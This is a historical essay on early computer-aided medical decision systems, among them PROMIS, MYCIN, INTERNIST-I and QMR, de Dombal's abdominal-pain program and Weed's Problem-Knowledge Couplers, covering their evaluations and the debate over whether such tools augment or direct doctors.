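Suppose a doctor has found that a patient's blood pressure is high. She starts at the master frame, where she chooses whether to read or add to a part of the record. Under "add to", she touches "problem list". She then picks the cardiovascular system, and the next frame shows possible diagnoses for it. She touches "hypertension" and enters the details in a further frame. Each answer determines which frame comes next, until the software has enough information to write a complete description of the problem. It shows her the entry to check, then stores it with the date, the time and her name.

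So far she has supplied all the facts about the patient, although someone else wrote the list of diagnoses. When she now orders a drug, the screen shows her, without her asking, the usual dose, side effects, interactions with other drugs and with laboratory tests, and cost. She must also say which problem the drug is for. If she orders a test instead, she sees its risks, normal range and cost, and the reasons not to use it. For a problem without a known cause, the frames suggest possible diagnoses and tests that would rule some of them out.

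PROMIS files everybody else's work the same way. The laboratory technician's result goes under the problem that prompted the test, and a nurse can call up a patient's outstanding orders problem by problem. Patients enter their own histories at the terminal.

Displaying information that the doctor had not asked for could have helped in Weed's example of guanethidine and amitriptyline. A doctor raising the guanethidine dose would have seen the interaction while writing the order, if the frame listed it. The invented woman with unexplained anaemia is a harder case because PROMIS did not attach the initial data base to particular problems. A low haemoglobin found on admission would not have been linked to a problem until somebody touched "problem list" and added it.

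The method depended on speed. In *The technology of PROMIS*, Jan Schultz, the system's principal software developer, and Davis (1979) reported that it handled most selections in about 230 milliseconds and had run on a ward for several years with almost no time out of service. At that speed, a doctor making a ten-frame entry would wait about two and a half seconds in total, compared with 20 seconds at two seconds per frame, the upper limit for most hospital systems of the day.

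### Passive and interventionist systems

The Office of Technology Assessment distinguished two ways for a computer to support clinical decisions. A passive system provides information only when a doctor asks for it. An interventionist system provides it automatically when it is needed, because its designers assume that doctors rarely stop to consult a computer but will use what is put in front of them.

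The distinction is about who starts the exchange and has little to do with how sophisticated the advice is. A program at Beth Israel Hospital in Boston asked the doctor questions about a patient's acid-base balance and recommended a treatment. The agency called it passive because the doctor had to choose to run it. By contrast, Technicon's system at El Camino Hospital in California intervened in a small way by printing abnormal laboratory results in heavier ink. It also held about 2,000 frames of reference material that appeared only on request.

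Two early studies from the Regenstrief Institute at Indiana University found that doctors responded to more events when a computer prompted them. In a diabetes clinic, doctors responded to 36% of medication-related events with computer reminders and 11% without them. The larger study used 390 sets of rules in a general medical clinic. Doctors who received the computer's recommendations detected and responded to twice as many events as the control group, and their response rate fell when they moved into the control group. The researchers concluded, in line with Weed's thinking, that the doctors had known what to do but could not keep up with all the information in a busy clinic.

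These results are process measures. The reminders were also much less demanding than PROMIS, since a doctor could read one and carry on as before. The studies therefore support showing doctors information they have not asked for, but they give no evidence about requiring doctors to follow a set path, as PROMIS also did.

### Whether a tool that directs still augments

The agency said that PROMIS "directs the process of clinical care". Staff had to follow its decision logic and give a reason for any action. They could add information of their own, but the structure was more rigid than in other systems.

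Much of this is compatible with Engelbart's definition of augmentation, which concerns what a person becomes able to understand and solve. The definition does not specify who must start the exchange, so unrequested advice can count. Engelbart also expected new tools to force people to change how they work. In PROMIS the doctor named the problem and chose the treatment, and the Office of Technology Assessment stressed that the physician remained responsible for decisions. By that reasoning, the software took over the work of remembering while the doctor still made the judgments.

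Engelbart's architect decides what to look at next, and the computer "clerk" follows. In PROMIS, the doctor picked an answer on each screen, or frame, but the software picked the next question. A doctor who wanted to think about the patient in a different order still had to follow the order of the frames. The people who wrote the frames also largely took over the second of the four steps, listing the options.

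How much choosing from a list narrowed the doctor's thinking depends on how often the right option was missing. Robertson, Newell and Ramakrishna, computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University, reported in *ZOG* (1977) that PROMIS users typed a response instead of touching one about 1% of the time. They took typing as a sign that no suitable option was on the screen, and thought the library clearly adequate. The figure probably understates how often options were missing, because touching a nearly right answer is quicker than typing the right one, and users may never have thought of an option that the list left out. Testing this would mean comparing what doctors entered with what they would have written without the list.

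Much therefore depended on the people who wrote the medical frames. The Vermont staff researched each frame, had recognised experts review it, and added numbered references to articles in the university's medical library. They revised the frames when new studies appeared. They also proposed a central organisation to develop, check and certify frames for every hospital that used such a system. The Office of Technology Assessment thought one might be needed, because the system would lose its credibility if each hospital could enter unproven treatments as options. Critics also worried that a doctor who departed from the computer's guidelines might be sued and have to justify the departure. That risk gives doctors a reason to follow the guidelines even when they are wrong.

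PROMIS seems to have augmented doctors' decisions while replacing their own methods of reaching them. Weed intended the replacement because he thought many doctors' methods were poor. The early evaluations did not settle whether PROMIS helped doctors understand their patients better, as Engelbart's definition of augmentation requires.

### The vote on the ward

In 1975 the staff of the gynaecology service voted on whether to keep PROMIS. All the nurses and a majority of the house officers (doctors in training), who were its main users, voted to keep it. The attending physicians, the senior doctors in charge of the patients, voted eight to six to stop using it.

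The other two systems the agency studied were better received, and their developers had treated users differently. COSTAR (Computer Stored Ambulatory Record) served the Harvard Community Health Plan, a prepaid group practice in Boston.

| System | Who settled the design | What staff made of it |
|---|---|---|
| Technicon, El Camino Hospital | The hospital's doctors, working with the company's programmers | 78% of physicians used it |
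| COSTAR, Harvard Community Health Plan | Each specialty group chose its own form | 87% of doctors and nurses preferred it to a manual system |
| PROMIS, University of Vermont | The developers, who insisted that staff adapt | Nurses and most house officers for keeping it, senior doctors narrowly against |

The Office of Technology Assessment thought familiarity explained much of the difference in attitudes, because regular users of all these systems supported them more strongly than occasional users did. Habit could also explain the vote. House officers were still learning a method and may have welcomed one that supplied the relevant facts. Senior doctors already had a method, and PROMIS asked them to give it up and to record a reason for each order where anyone on the ward could read it. The nurses, by contrast, gained access to those reasons. The vote cannot separate the two explanations,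 because the people with the strongest habits also used the system least.

A vote also doesn't measure whether patients did better. The National Center for Health Services Research gave the University of Vermont a contract to compare PROMIS with a paper problem-oriented record in the same clinical setting, which would have separated the effect of the computer from that of Weed's format. But the study group found that a valid comparison would require processing the data from the paper records by computer too. El Camino Hospital, which had a simpler question to answer, found that errors in giving medicines fell by about half after the Technicon system was introduced. In 1977 the Vermont group could show that PROMIS worked reliably and that most of its regular users wanted it, but had no comparable figure for errors.

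### ZOG and Engelbart

Outside medicine, PROMIS had its clearest influence on ZOG, a menu system developed at Carnegie Mellon. The Pittsburgh group had built a first version in 1972 for a summer workshop but shelved it because terminals were then too slow. McCracken and Akscyn (1984), in *Experience with the ZOG Human-Computer Interface System*, date its revival to 1975, after the group had become familiar with PROMIS. In their work on ZOG, Robertson and colleagues wrote that the basic idea was "not ours" and credited it to the PROMIS group in Vermont. Two of them, George Robertson and Allen Newell, had served on a federal committee that advised on PROMIS.

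They wanted to find uses for the touch screens and linked frames outside the hospital. In 1983 the aircraft carrier USS *Carl Vinson* left on its first deployment with a version of ZOG running on 28 networked computers, which its officers used to help manage the ship.

ZOG used the same kind of frames, but its designers, McCracken and Akscyn, held that an interface should be a flexible tool "under the total control of the user", with any intelligence "frozen" in the content and arrangement of the frames. The medical knowledge in PROMIS was frozen in this way too, since experts had written it all in advance. PROMIS was directive because of a rule that staff had to go through the frames to record or order anything. A hospital could have kept the frames and dropped the rule, although by the agency's reasoning many doctors would then have stopped looking at the frames.

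Engelbart's group and Weed's both presented at the Association for Computing Machinery's conference on the history of personal workstations in January 1986. In *Workstation History and the Augmented Knowledge Workshop*, Engelbart (1986) recast his framework as a "tool system" of hardware and software and a "human system" of everything else that extends people's abilities. He wanted the two to evolve together. In Engelbart's terms, Weed had designed much of his human system on paper in the 1960s, and his group then built it into the tool system. *A History of the Promis Technology*, by Schultz, presented the Vermont system as "an effective human interface".

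Weed's and Engelbart's projects are better described as parallel than as one influencing the other. Engelbart published his framework five years before work on PROMIS began, and both laboratories built networks of linked text, but the documented borrowing was by researchers in Pittsburgh from Weed's laboratory in Vermont. The two men shared a platform in 1986, but that does not show that either had influenced the other when the systems were being designed.

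Both also ran into trouble because they needed many years of steady funding and depended on government grants. From 1974 Engelbart's funders increasingly paid for applications that other organisations had chosen, and in 1977 his institute transferred the system to a commercial company. Engelbart later wrote that it isn't the market's fault if someone fails to sell it something it isn't ready for.

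### The end of the project

The Vermont group estimated in 1977 that PROMIS needed another two to five years of development before anyone could market it. The federal National Center for Health Services Research had cut its grants for medical information systems from $4.6 million in fiscal 1974 to $3.3 million in 1976, and some projects closed. Investigators complained that funding was sporadic and that they had to win approval again each year.

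PROMIS was also hard to justify financially. Hospitals justified these systems mainly by what they saved on handling information. El Camino put its net saving at $30,000 to $50,000 a month, nearly all of it in labour. PROMIS did no payroll or accounting, although the design allowed for a billing program later. Its main promise was better decisions, which do not appear in a hospital's budget. Money is therefore the most likely reason the project ended, but this is an inference from the circumstances. The senior doctors' vote cannot have ended it alone, because the group installed the new version on another floor the following year.

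According to the National Library of Medicine's *Patient/Problem Oriented Medical Record System (PROMIS) Archives*, a guide to the papers that Schultz and a colleague donated in 2018, PROMIS went through four generations of hardware and software and reached over 60,000 frames. The group installed it at the teaching hospital and several primary care sites. Medical experts could add and revise the frames without writing code, using the same core program that managed patients' records. No working copy of the software survives. Schultz and Weed eventually left the university and started several medical records businesses.

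## Expert systems that tried to give the diagnosis

While Weed's group in Vermont wrote frames to guide doctors towards a decision, other American laboratories were developing expert systems, programs meant to reach the decision as well as an expert would. The program held a specialist's knowledge. A doctor typed in the facts of a case, and the program listed the options and chose a diagnosis or prescription. The clinician still had to gather the data and act. Weed criticised these systems because he distrusted the expert judgement they were meant to copy.

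### MYCIN's rules

MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and colleagues developed at Stanford University in the 1970s, recommended antibiotics for serious infections. Each of its rules linked facts about a patient to a conclusion and gave the strength of the evidence as a number. For example, one invented rule might count a headache lasting a week before admission as evidence of strength 0.4 for tuberculous meningitis, and another might count a spinal fluid finding as evidence of strength 0.5. MYCIN would combine them by adding half of the remaining distance to certainty to the first number, which gives 0.4 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.7.

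The program worked backwards from the question of which organisms needed treatment. It found the rules that could answer that question and asked the doctor for the facts those rules required. It then picked drugs to cover the likely organisms and checked for allergies and other reasons to avoid them. A doctor who doubted the advice could ask for a justification.

Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, tested MYCIN on ten difficult cases of meningitis from a county hospital. The program, five infectious disease specialists on the Stanford faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed from the same written summaries, before anyone had identified the organism. The researchers added the treatments the patients had received. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all the prescriptions, without knowing who had written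 them or that one prescriber was a computer.

| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" | Cases in which the drugs missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 0 |
| Research fellow | 60% | 1 |
| Doctors who treated the patients | 57.5% | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists, on average | 55.5% | 2 between them |
| Resident | 45% | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 3 |

MYCIN scored highest, with 52 acceptable ratings out of 80 on ten cases, against 50 for the best of the faculty specialists. The low scores partly reflect disagreement among the judges. In one case MYCIN prescribed penicillin, as four of the judges did, but the other four wanted a second drug as well and marked penicillin alone as unacceptable. It is fair to conclude that MYCIN prescribed about as well as specialists did from a written summary, and that it used drugs sparingly. The treating doctors had also covered every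 organism, but they used two or three drugs in eight of the ten cases, and in six of those eight one drug or none would have been enough.

MYCIN never went into routine use. Yu and colleagues had left open whether practising doctors would accept it, what it would cost and who would be legally responsible. MYCIN also answered only one kind of question, and most doctors face dozens of kinds in a day. Rule-based programs are hard to extend because each new rule can interact with the old ones in ways its author did not foresee.

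### Scoring diseases in INTERNIST-I

A group at the University of Pittsburgh built a diagnostic program meant to cover all of internal medicine. Jack Myers, a former chairman of medicine there, had a photographic memory and such a reputation for diagnosis that other leading clinicians brought him their hardest cases. Harry Pople, a computer scientist, studied how Myers reasoned aloud, and Randolph Miller joined them as a medical student. By 1982 the program, INTERNIST-I, held profiles of more than 500 diseases and about 3,550 possible findings, the product of 15 person-years of work.

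*INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982) describes a program that scored diseases using three kinds of number. The "evoking strength", from 0 to 5, rated how strongly a finding suggested a particular disease. The "frequency", from 1 to 5, rated how often patients with the disease had the finding. The "import", also from 1 to 5, rated how much a finding needed explaining, whatever the disease. A disease gained points for findings it explained and lost points for expected findings that the patient lacked and for findings it left unexplained.

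Suppose a patient who has been drinking heavily comes in with jaundice, a fever and a swollen knee, and the doctor wants the program's score for alcoholic hepatitis. The weights in the next table come from the program's profile of that disease, except the import of the swollen knee, which is assumed. The table leaves out the point or two for age and sex.

| Finding | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|
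| Recent drinking | Evoking strength 2 | +10 |
| Spider-shaped blood vessels on the skin | Evoking strength 2 | +10 |
| Bilirubin, a bile pigment, in the urine | Evoking strength 2 | +10 |
| Jaundice | Evoking strength 1 | +4 |
| Fever | Evoking strength 0 | +1 |
| Normal appetite, though most patients lose theirs | Frequency 4 | −15 |
| Swollen knee, not in the disease profile | Import 3 | −10 |
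| Total | | +10 |

INTERNIST-I interpreted a score of 10 by comparing it with the scores of competing diseases. Two diseases competed if together they explained no more of the patient's findings than one of them did alone. Alcoholic hepatitis leaves only the knee unexplained, while viral hepatitis leaves both the knee and the drinking unexplained, so the two are competitors. Gout explains the knee but not the jaundice, so the program treated it as a possible second illness.

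If the leading disease was at least 90 points ahead of its nearest competitor, the program concluded that the patient had it. A finding that occurs in only one disease earned 80 points, so one such finding was not enough by itself. When the gap was smaller, the program asked for more findings to confirm the leading disease, eliminate competitors when there were many, or distinguish between the last few. After reaching a conclusion, it removed the findings that the disease explained and started again on the rest, in this case the knee. It could not revise a conclusion if later evidence contradicted it.

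In this example, the program counted jaundice and bilirubin in the urine as separate evidence, although they usually come from the same disturbance. Miller and colleagues reported that this gave too much weight to the most common explanation for a group of related findings.

### The hard cases of 1969

Miller and colleagues tested INTERNIST-I on 19 cases from 1969 that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published as exercises, in which an invited expert reasons through a difficult case before the pathologist gives the answer. They compared the program with the invited experts and with the doctors who had treated the patients at Massachusetts General Hospital. The cases contained 43 main diagnoses.

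| | INTERNIST-I | Hospital doctors | Invited experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and definite | 17 | 23 | 29 |
| Correct but tentative | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Missed | 18 | 15 | 8 |
| Diagnoses named that the patient did not have | 11 | 13 | 13 |

The program found 58% of the diagnoses, the hospital doctors 65% and the experts 81%. That is impressive for a method as simple as adding up points. But the researchers had started with 42 cases and dropped 23 because at least one main diagnosis was missing from the knowledge base. Dropping them made the test of the program's reasoning fair, but it overstated the program's usefulness, since a doctor with a puzzling patient can't know in advance whether the program covers the disease.

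The program's most common type of error, with six instances, was attributing a finding to the wrong cause. In one case it attributed a patient's low potassium to a brain disturbance caused by liver failure. Low potassium can help bring on that disturbance, so the program should have looked for a separate cause. It also could not track how symptoms changed over time. Miller later compared appendicitis, in which pain near the navel moves to the lower right of the abdomen over several hours, with Crohn's disease, in which the pain may have been on the right for months. Apart from a label of "acute" or "chronic", patients with the two diseases could look identical to the program.

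Miller and colleagues concluded that INTERNIST-I was not reliable enough for clinical use. They described it as one of many tools for "extending the capabilities of the physician", but its design left the physician little to do except supply findings. This reversed the roles in Engelbart's example, where the architect designs and the computer does the clerical work.

### From oracle to reference book

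The builders came to think their main mistake was having the program take in the facts of a case and give the diagnosis. *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems* (Miller and Masarie, 1990) argued that early developers had chosen an overambitious model of how a computer should help, and that this was partly why doctors had not taken up diagnostic programs. The title likens such a program to an oracle, a word Weed had applied to doctors.

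Some of the reasons were practical. Miller (2010), in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis*, recalls that one consultation took 60 to 90 minutes of a clinician's time, mostly spent translating the case into the program's vocabulary and waiting. Only people with an account on a computer at Stanford could run the program. The deeper reason he gives is that doctors facing a hard case usually still have a partial answer and a particular question, and INTERNIST-I made no use of either.

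Improving the program would also have taken a great deal of work. Pople wanted a successor that could reason about time, anatomy and severity. Myers, who would have had to supply the knowledge, said that he had already given the project ten years and did not have another hundred left. Journals also rarely recorded in enough detail how an illness unfolded.

In the mid-1980s Miller and Myers built Quick Medical Reference, or QMR, which kept INTERNIST-I's medical knowledge but changed what doctors could do with it. It ran on a personal computer and answered in seconds or minutes. A doctor could use it as a textbook and look up the most common findings in a disease. She could also enter a few findings and get a ranked list of possible diagnoses. For example, fever, a heart murmur, a slightly enlarged spleen and anaemia produced a list of 135, with an infection of the heart valves at the top.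 Or she could propose a diagnosis herself and see which findings supported it, which expected ones were absent and what to check next. QMR still offered the full INTERNIST-I style of consultation.

Myers's standards probably explain why the knowledge outlived the first program. Despite his memory, he insisted that a disease profile include only findings that two separate groups had reported in patients they had seen themselves. Each profile took a contributor two to four weeks and drew on 50 to 250 articles. The evoking strengths still came largely from the judgement of Myers and other senior clinicians.

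A company began selling QMR in the early 1990s, but the program is no longer on the market. Miller suspects that sales faltered because buyers got too little training. At medical meetings he had found that even very able doctors could not use the program productively after an hour's lecture. They had to sit down with an experienced user and work on problems of their own. His explanation fits Engelbart's view that training is part of the tool, but he offers it as a hypothesis and has no sales figures to test it.

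### Doctors using the programs

Most early studies tested the program alone. In *Performance of Four Computer-Based Diagnostic Systems*, Berner, Webster and colleagues (1994) entered 105 difficult cases into QMR and three similar programs, which listed the correct diagnosis in 52% to 71% of cases. But QMR's builders had designed it for a doctor to use, so the more relevant question was how using it changed the doctor's diagnosis.

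*Enhancement of clinicians' diagnostic reasoning by computer-based consultation* (Friedman, Elstein and Wolf, 1999) tested this with two programs, QMR and ILIAD, at three American medical centres that had not developed either one. The 216 participants were divided equally among faculty physicians, senior residents and fourth-year medical students. After training, each worked through nine difficult cases based on real patients. For each case, they listed possible diagnoses first without a program and then with one.

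The correct diagnosis was on the list in 39.5% of cases before consultation and 45.4% after it. After using the program, doctors added the correct diagnosis in 232 cases, about 20% of those they had got wrong, and dropped it in 117 cases, about 15% of those they had got right. Students gained more than residents and faculty, and users of QMR gained more than users of ILIAD.

The study design probably makes the programs look slightly better than they were. Everyone saw each case twice, and no group took a second look without a computer, so some of the 232 gains may have come from thinking again. Even if the programs produced all the gains, the result is modest for two decades of work. In the same year, Overhage, Tierney and McDonald (1999) concluded in *Clinical Decision Support in Ambulatory Care* that there was little evidence that diagnostic programs were useful. The simple reminders from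 their own institute, Regenstrief, did not attempt diagnosis and had a much better record.

### Abdominal pain in Leeds

The most successful diagnostic program of the period was much narrower. F. T. de Dombal, a surgeon at the University of Leeds, chose sudden abdominal pain because it is common, it has few likely causes, and surgery usually gives a definite diagnosis. His program used statistics from past patients instead of an expert's opinions.

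The program combined them with Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. In the group's first trial, 28% of the patients had appendicitis. Suppose 60% of patients with appendicitis say the pain has moved to the lower right, and 10% of the other patients do (both figures are invented). Of 1,000 patients, 280 would have appendicitis, and 168 of those would report the shift, as would 72 of the other 720. A patient who reports it therefore has a 168 in 240, or 70%, chance of appendicitis. The program repeated this calculation for each finding and each disease. It treated the findings as independent of one another, so it too could count related evidence twice.

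During 1971 de Dombal's team ran the program on 304 patients and kept its answers from the surgeons. It was right in 91.8% of cases. The most senior doctor to see each patient was right in 79.6%, and the registrars, surgeons in training who had collected the data for the program, were right in 77%. The comparison with the registrars is more informative because they and the computer had the same facts, so the gap came from how each combined them. The surgeons watched six patients with appendicitis for more than eight hours before operating, because they had at first thought the pain harmless. The computer identified 84 of the 85 appendicitis cases.

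De Dombal's team wanted the program to support surgeons, although these figures look like a case for replacing them. They compared it to a stethoscope, whose evidence a doctor is free to disregard. Later results gave them good reason for caution. As the trial continued to 552 patients, the surgeons themselves improved. The share of appendixes that burst before surgery fell from 36% to 4%, then moved back towards its old level after the trial ended, which suggests that the program had not taught the surgeons anything lasting.

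Adams, Chan and colleagues tried the system in eight British hospitals with more than 250 doctors and 16,737 patients (*Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain*, 1986). The first doctor to see the patient, usually a junior one, made the correct diagnosis in 45.6% of cases before the system was introduced and 65.3% afterwards. The share of burst appendixes fell from 23.7% to 11.5%, and the rate of operations that found nothing needing surgery fell by almost half. Deaths fell from 1.20% to 0.92%, a difference that could easily be chance. The fall in burst appendixes matters more than any evidence Weed's supporters had in the 1970s, because it is a patient outcome rather than a process measure.

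But the computer arrived with other things. Doctors had to fill in a standard form that asked every patient the same questions, and some received regular reports on how accurate they had been. In four of the hospitals, Adams and colleagues divided the doctors into groups to separate the parts:

| Arrangement | Correct initial diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Before the system | 45.7% |
| Form only | 56.7% |
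| Form and computer | 64.8% |
| Form, computer and feedback | At least 68% at every hospital |

The form alone accounted for 11 of the 19 points gained with the form and the computer together, though in a statistical analysis the two contributed about equally. Part of the effect may simply be that doctors recorded a diagnosis more often. Before the trial, the first doctor had recorded none for 14% of patients, which counted as an error, and this fell to 2%. The rest fits Weed's argument that staff should collect a fixed set of data before anyone reasons about the case. No comparison of the record he designed had supported that argument as well.

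The computer itself did worse than in 1971. Its most probable diagnosis matched the final one in 68% of the cases entered, or slightly more than 70% including the cases that doctors had considered too obvious to enter. Overhage and colleagues note that the system performed less well outside Leeds. Patients differ between hospitals, and junior doctors' findings are probably less reliable than a registrar's. Either would make the program less accurate, because it depends entirely on the examining doctor's findings.

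The study compared one period with another and did not assign patients at random, so general improvements in care may have inflated the gains. Adams and colleagues tried to limit this by starting the parts at different times in the four hospitals. Doctors obtained the computer's answer in about 75% of the cases where they could have, often because a research assistant typed in the data, and 30% of those who answered a survey said using the system took too long on busy shifts.

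### Friedman's theorem

In 2009 Charles Friedman, who had led the trial of QMR and ILIAD, proposed a "fundamental theorem" of informatics, the field that studies how people use information and computers. The theorem is that a person working in partnership with an information resource is better than the same person without it. *Applied Interdisciplinary Theory in Health Informatics*, a textbook, treats it as perhaps the most basic theory in the field. Miller thought it captured the principle behind QMR, that clinicians rather than programs solve diagnostic problems.

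Despite its name, the theorem has no proof, and it works better as a test that a system can fail. Friedman added that the resource must offer something the person does not already know, and that nobody can tell whether the two will do better together by studying each separately. His own trial illustrates both points. Students, who knew least, gained most, and the same programs that led users to some correct diagnoses led them away from others. In a later article he applied the idea to informatics in general, saying that supported people "will be better". *Note on Friedman's 'what informatics is and isn't'*, a letter in reply, found this thought-provoking but raised several objections.

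The theorem compares the assisted clinician with the clinician alone, but not with the AI alone. If de Dombal had shown the program's answers to the registrars in 1971 and their accuracy had risen from 77% to 85%, the theorem would have held, even though the program alone was more accurate than that.

For most of the period this omission mattered little. INTERNIST-I could not be used until a clinician had examined the patient and spent an hour or more translating the findings into its vocabulary, so the program's performance alone could be measured in a laboratory, but a clinic could not run that way. The omission matters more with language models, which can read a case in ordinary prose.

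## Problem-Knowledge Couplers and Weed's case for putting knowledge in tools

Weed drew a gloomier lesson from PROMIS than most of the staff who had used it. From his desk, he could follow each step a doctor took with a patient, and he saw doctors skip steps to save time, leave out important questions and miss obvious possibilities. *What your doctor doesn't know could kill you* (Gaither, 2002), a *Boston Globe Magazine* profile, reports that Weed wondered why anyone was thrilled to send a drug order to the pharmacy at the speed of light when the doctor should never have written it. "We're computerizing chaos," he said. In 1982 he retired from the University of Vermont and, with his wife, one of his sons and a friend, started the PKC Corporation to write a new kind of software, the Problem-Knowledge Coupler.

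Each Coupler deals with one problem, such as headache or diabetes. The patient and the clinic's staff answer a fixed set of questions, and the Coupler matches (or "couples") their answers with information about that problem from the medical literature. It then lists the possible causes or treatments, with the evidence for and against each. By 2002 the company had about 80 Couplers.

### Where knowledge gets lost

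In *New connections between medical knowledge and patient care*, published in the *BMJ*, Weed (1997) compared medicine to a transmission line that loses voltage. He argued that medical schools teach students only part of what researchers know. Students forget some of it, and some of the rest goes out of date. In a short visit, a doctor must then recall the right pieces and match them to the details of one patient, which Weed thought no unaided mind could do reliably. Overloaded doctors fall back on "clinical judgment", by which he meant a general impression that never links each finding to the diagnoses it bears on. People who can't afford or reach a doctor get little of this knowledge.

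A doctor who does fairly well at every stage of learning and using medical knowledge can still miss most of the facts that matter to a particular patient. Suppose the doctor once learned 80% of those facts, remembers 80% of what they learned, has kept 80% of that up to date, and thinks of 80% of the remainder during the visit. Only 41% of the relevant facts reach the patient. These figures are invented, and the argument is weaker for common illnesses, where a few well-remembered facts are often enough. Gaither notes that a doctor's most likely guess is right for most patients, but Weed was worried about the others.

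Weed's remedy was to keep medical knowledge in software that a central organisation updates and that doctors and patients use routinely, much as a scientist uses a microscope. He wanted them to use it for ordinary visits as well as puzzling ones. This makes sense, since a doctor who has overlooked a diagnosis usually doesn't know that the case is puzzling. Weed also had a financial interest in the software. He declared in the article that he was president of the company that sold it.

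### Two stages of a decision

Weed divided a medical decision into two stages. The first is retrieving the relevant information and organising it into a usable form, and the second is using judgement to decide. Developers of artificial intelligence had mostly aimed at the second stage, with programs such as INTERNIST-I that tried to reproduce an expert's decision. Weed thought this was a mistake because an expert uses only as much information as one mind can recall and process, and a program that copies the expert copies that limit too.

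This objection is only partly fair to INTERNIST-I, whose builders took the findings for each disease from published studies. Weed's other objection applies even to a program that is never wrong. Choosing a treatment can mean weighing a longer life against worse side effects, and he argued that no computer or expert can replace the patient's own values and self-knowledge in that choice. He therefore wanted computers to do only the first stage, which was to show whether current knowledge gives a clear answer, gives none, or leaves several options about equal. People would do the rest.

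PKC's chief executive, Howard Pierce, told Gaither that he did not worry about malpractice suits because the software works like an enormous textbook, showing doctors their options without recommending actions.

The two stages are less separate than that suggests. Before any patient uses a coupler, someone at the company has to judge which diagnoses to list, which findings count towards each, and which entries go at the top of the screen. These judgements shape what the doctor and patient consider, as the frames in PROMIS did.

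### From 440 findings to a list

*Medicine's Missing Foundation for Health Care Reform* (2009), a five-part essay on The Health Care Blog by Weed and his son Lincoln, a lawyer, uses chest pain as its example. It first describes the usual approach, in which the doctor thinks of some likely causes, asks questions and orders tests that bear on them, and lets the early answers guide later questions. The Weeds call each of these steps a guess, however well educated, because it depends on what comes to that doctor's mind during the visit.

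Long before a patient's visit, researchers building a Coupler for chest pain search the literature and find about 100 conditions that can cause it, spread across most medical specialties. They describe each condition as a combination of findings that are simple and inexpensive to get from the patient's history, a physical examination and basic laboratory tests. The combinations include about 440 findings in total. When a patient comes in with chest pain, the patient and the staff go through all of them, regardless of which diagnosis anyone suspects.

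The software then compares the patient's positive findings with the 100 combinations, drops every condition for which the patient has none, and lists the rest with the findings present and absent for each. The doctor and patient read the list, decide what to investigate, and can look up the articles behind each entry. On The Health Care Blog, the Weeds say anyone can safely ignore the dropped conditions. That is true only if every patient with a condition has at least one of its listed findings and reports it correctly.

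A miniature Coupler with three diagnoses and six findings shows how the matching works. Its entries are invented and far too simple for real use. A dot marks a finding that counts towards a diagnosis. Angina is pain caused by narrowed arteries in the heart.

| Finding | This patient | Strained chest muscle | Angina | Clot in the lung |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pain sharper on a deep breath | Yes | ● | | ● |
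| Chest tender when pressed | No | ● | | |
| Heavy lifting in the past week | No | ● | | |
| Breathless | Yes | | ● | ● |
| Pain comes on with effort | No | | ● | |
| One calf swollen | No | | | ● |
| Findings present | | 1 of 3 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 |

A hurried doctor who heard that the pain was sharper on a deep breath might have suspected a muscle problem, pressed on the chest, and never asked about breathlessness or looked at the calves. With the Coupler, somebody has to check all six findings before anyone sees a diagnosis, so a first impression cannot lead the doctor to skip the checks that could point to a clot.

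### Counting findings and estimating probabilities

"Two of three" is not a probability. Suppose a practice sees 1,000 patients with chest pain, of whom 300 have a strained muscle, 60 have angina and five have a clot in the lung. Suppose also that 5% of the patients with strains, 5% of those with angina and 40% of those with clots give the exact set of answers in the table. That makes 15 patients with strains, three with angina and two with clots. If we ignore other causes, a patient who gives these answers has a 75% chance of a strain, 15% of angina and 10% of a clot. The clot is the least likely of the three, although the Coupler lists it first.

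A sensible doctor may still investigate the clot first, because there is a 10% chance that the patient has one and missing it could be fatal. The count of findings doesn't measure that chance or the danger.

In an exchange printed in *Medical Informatics' Questions* (The Permanente Journal, 2009), Michael Krall, a primary care physician who admired Weed, asked whether Couplers also had to use some kind of statistical ranking when the diagnosis is uncertain. The Weeds replied that ordinary rankings come from generalisations about large populations, while a Coupler ranks diagnoses by the evidence in the individual patient. They gave the example of a patient with severe fatigue who has five of the six typical findings of adrenocortical insufficiency, a rare shortage of hormones, and one of the five typical findings of a sleep disorder. They argued that the rare disease should come first for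 that patient. If the patient had three of the six findings and three of the five, they would also consider that sleep disorders are much more common.

How common a disease is matters in the first case too. If sleep disorders were a thousand times as common as adrenocortical insufficiency, the patient's answers would have to be a thousand times as likely in someone with adrenocortical insufficiency as in someone with a sleep disorder for the two diagnoses to be equally probable. Darkened skin with low blood sodium might be that strong a clue, but tiredness with a poor appetite would not. A simple count gives these findings equal weight, which INTERNIST-I's designers at least tried to avoid by weighting findings. "Typical findings" are also generalisations, since doctors learn what is typical of a disease by studying groups of people who have it.

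Couplers are good at keeping rare diseases in view. Weed often cited a 15-year-old girl whose case the *New England Journal of Medicine* described in 1996. She was breathless, exhausted and losing weight, and her doctors considered Addison's disease only after she had almost died. An expert who worked through the case for the journal never considered it. Gaither, who is not a doctor, entered the published facts into a Coupler. Addison's disease appeared at the top of the screen among conditions that a routine work-up may miss, with three of its six findings present. That is impressive, although pancreatic cancer also matched three of six. The published account had already put the facts in order, and Weed chose the case because doctors had missed the diagnosis, so the example is weak evidence of how often a Coupler would help.

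### The price in questions and false leads

At five seconds each, 440 findings would take about 37 minutes, and Gaither expected many doctors to object to spending close to that long on a case of flu. Weed answered that patients and nurses could deal with most of the questions before the doctor came in, and that 20 minutes spent getting the facts straight would save time and money later. In their reply to Krall, the Weeds added that patients and families are usually more willing than doctors to supply detailed data, because they have the most at stake and don't have other patients waiting.

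The Weeds also responded to Krall's use of the programmer's rule that bad data in means bad results out. They said that a Coupler precisely defines the data it needs, explains difficult questions, includes pictures to help with parts of the examination, and accepts "not sure" as an answer. These features would reduce errors, but they can't help a patient who misremembers.

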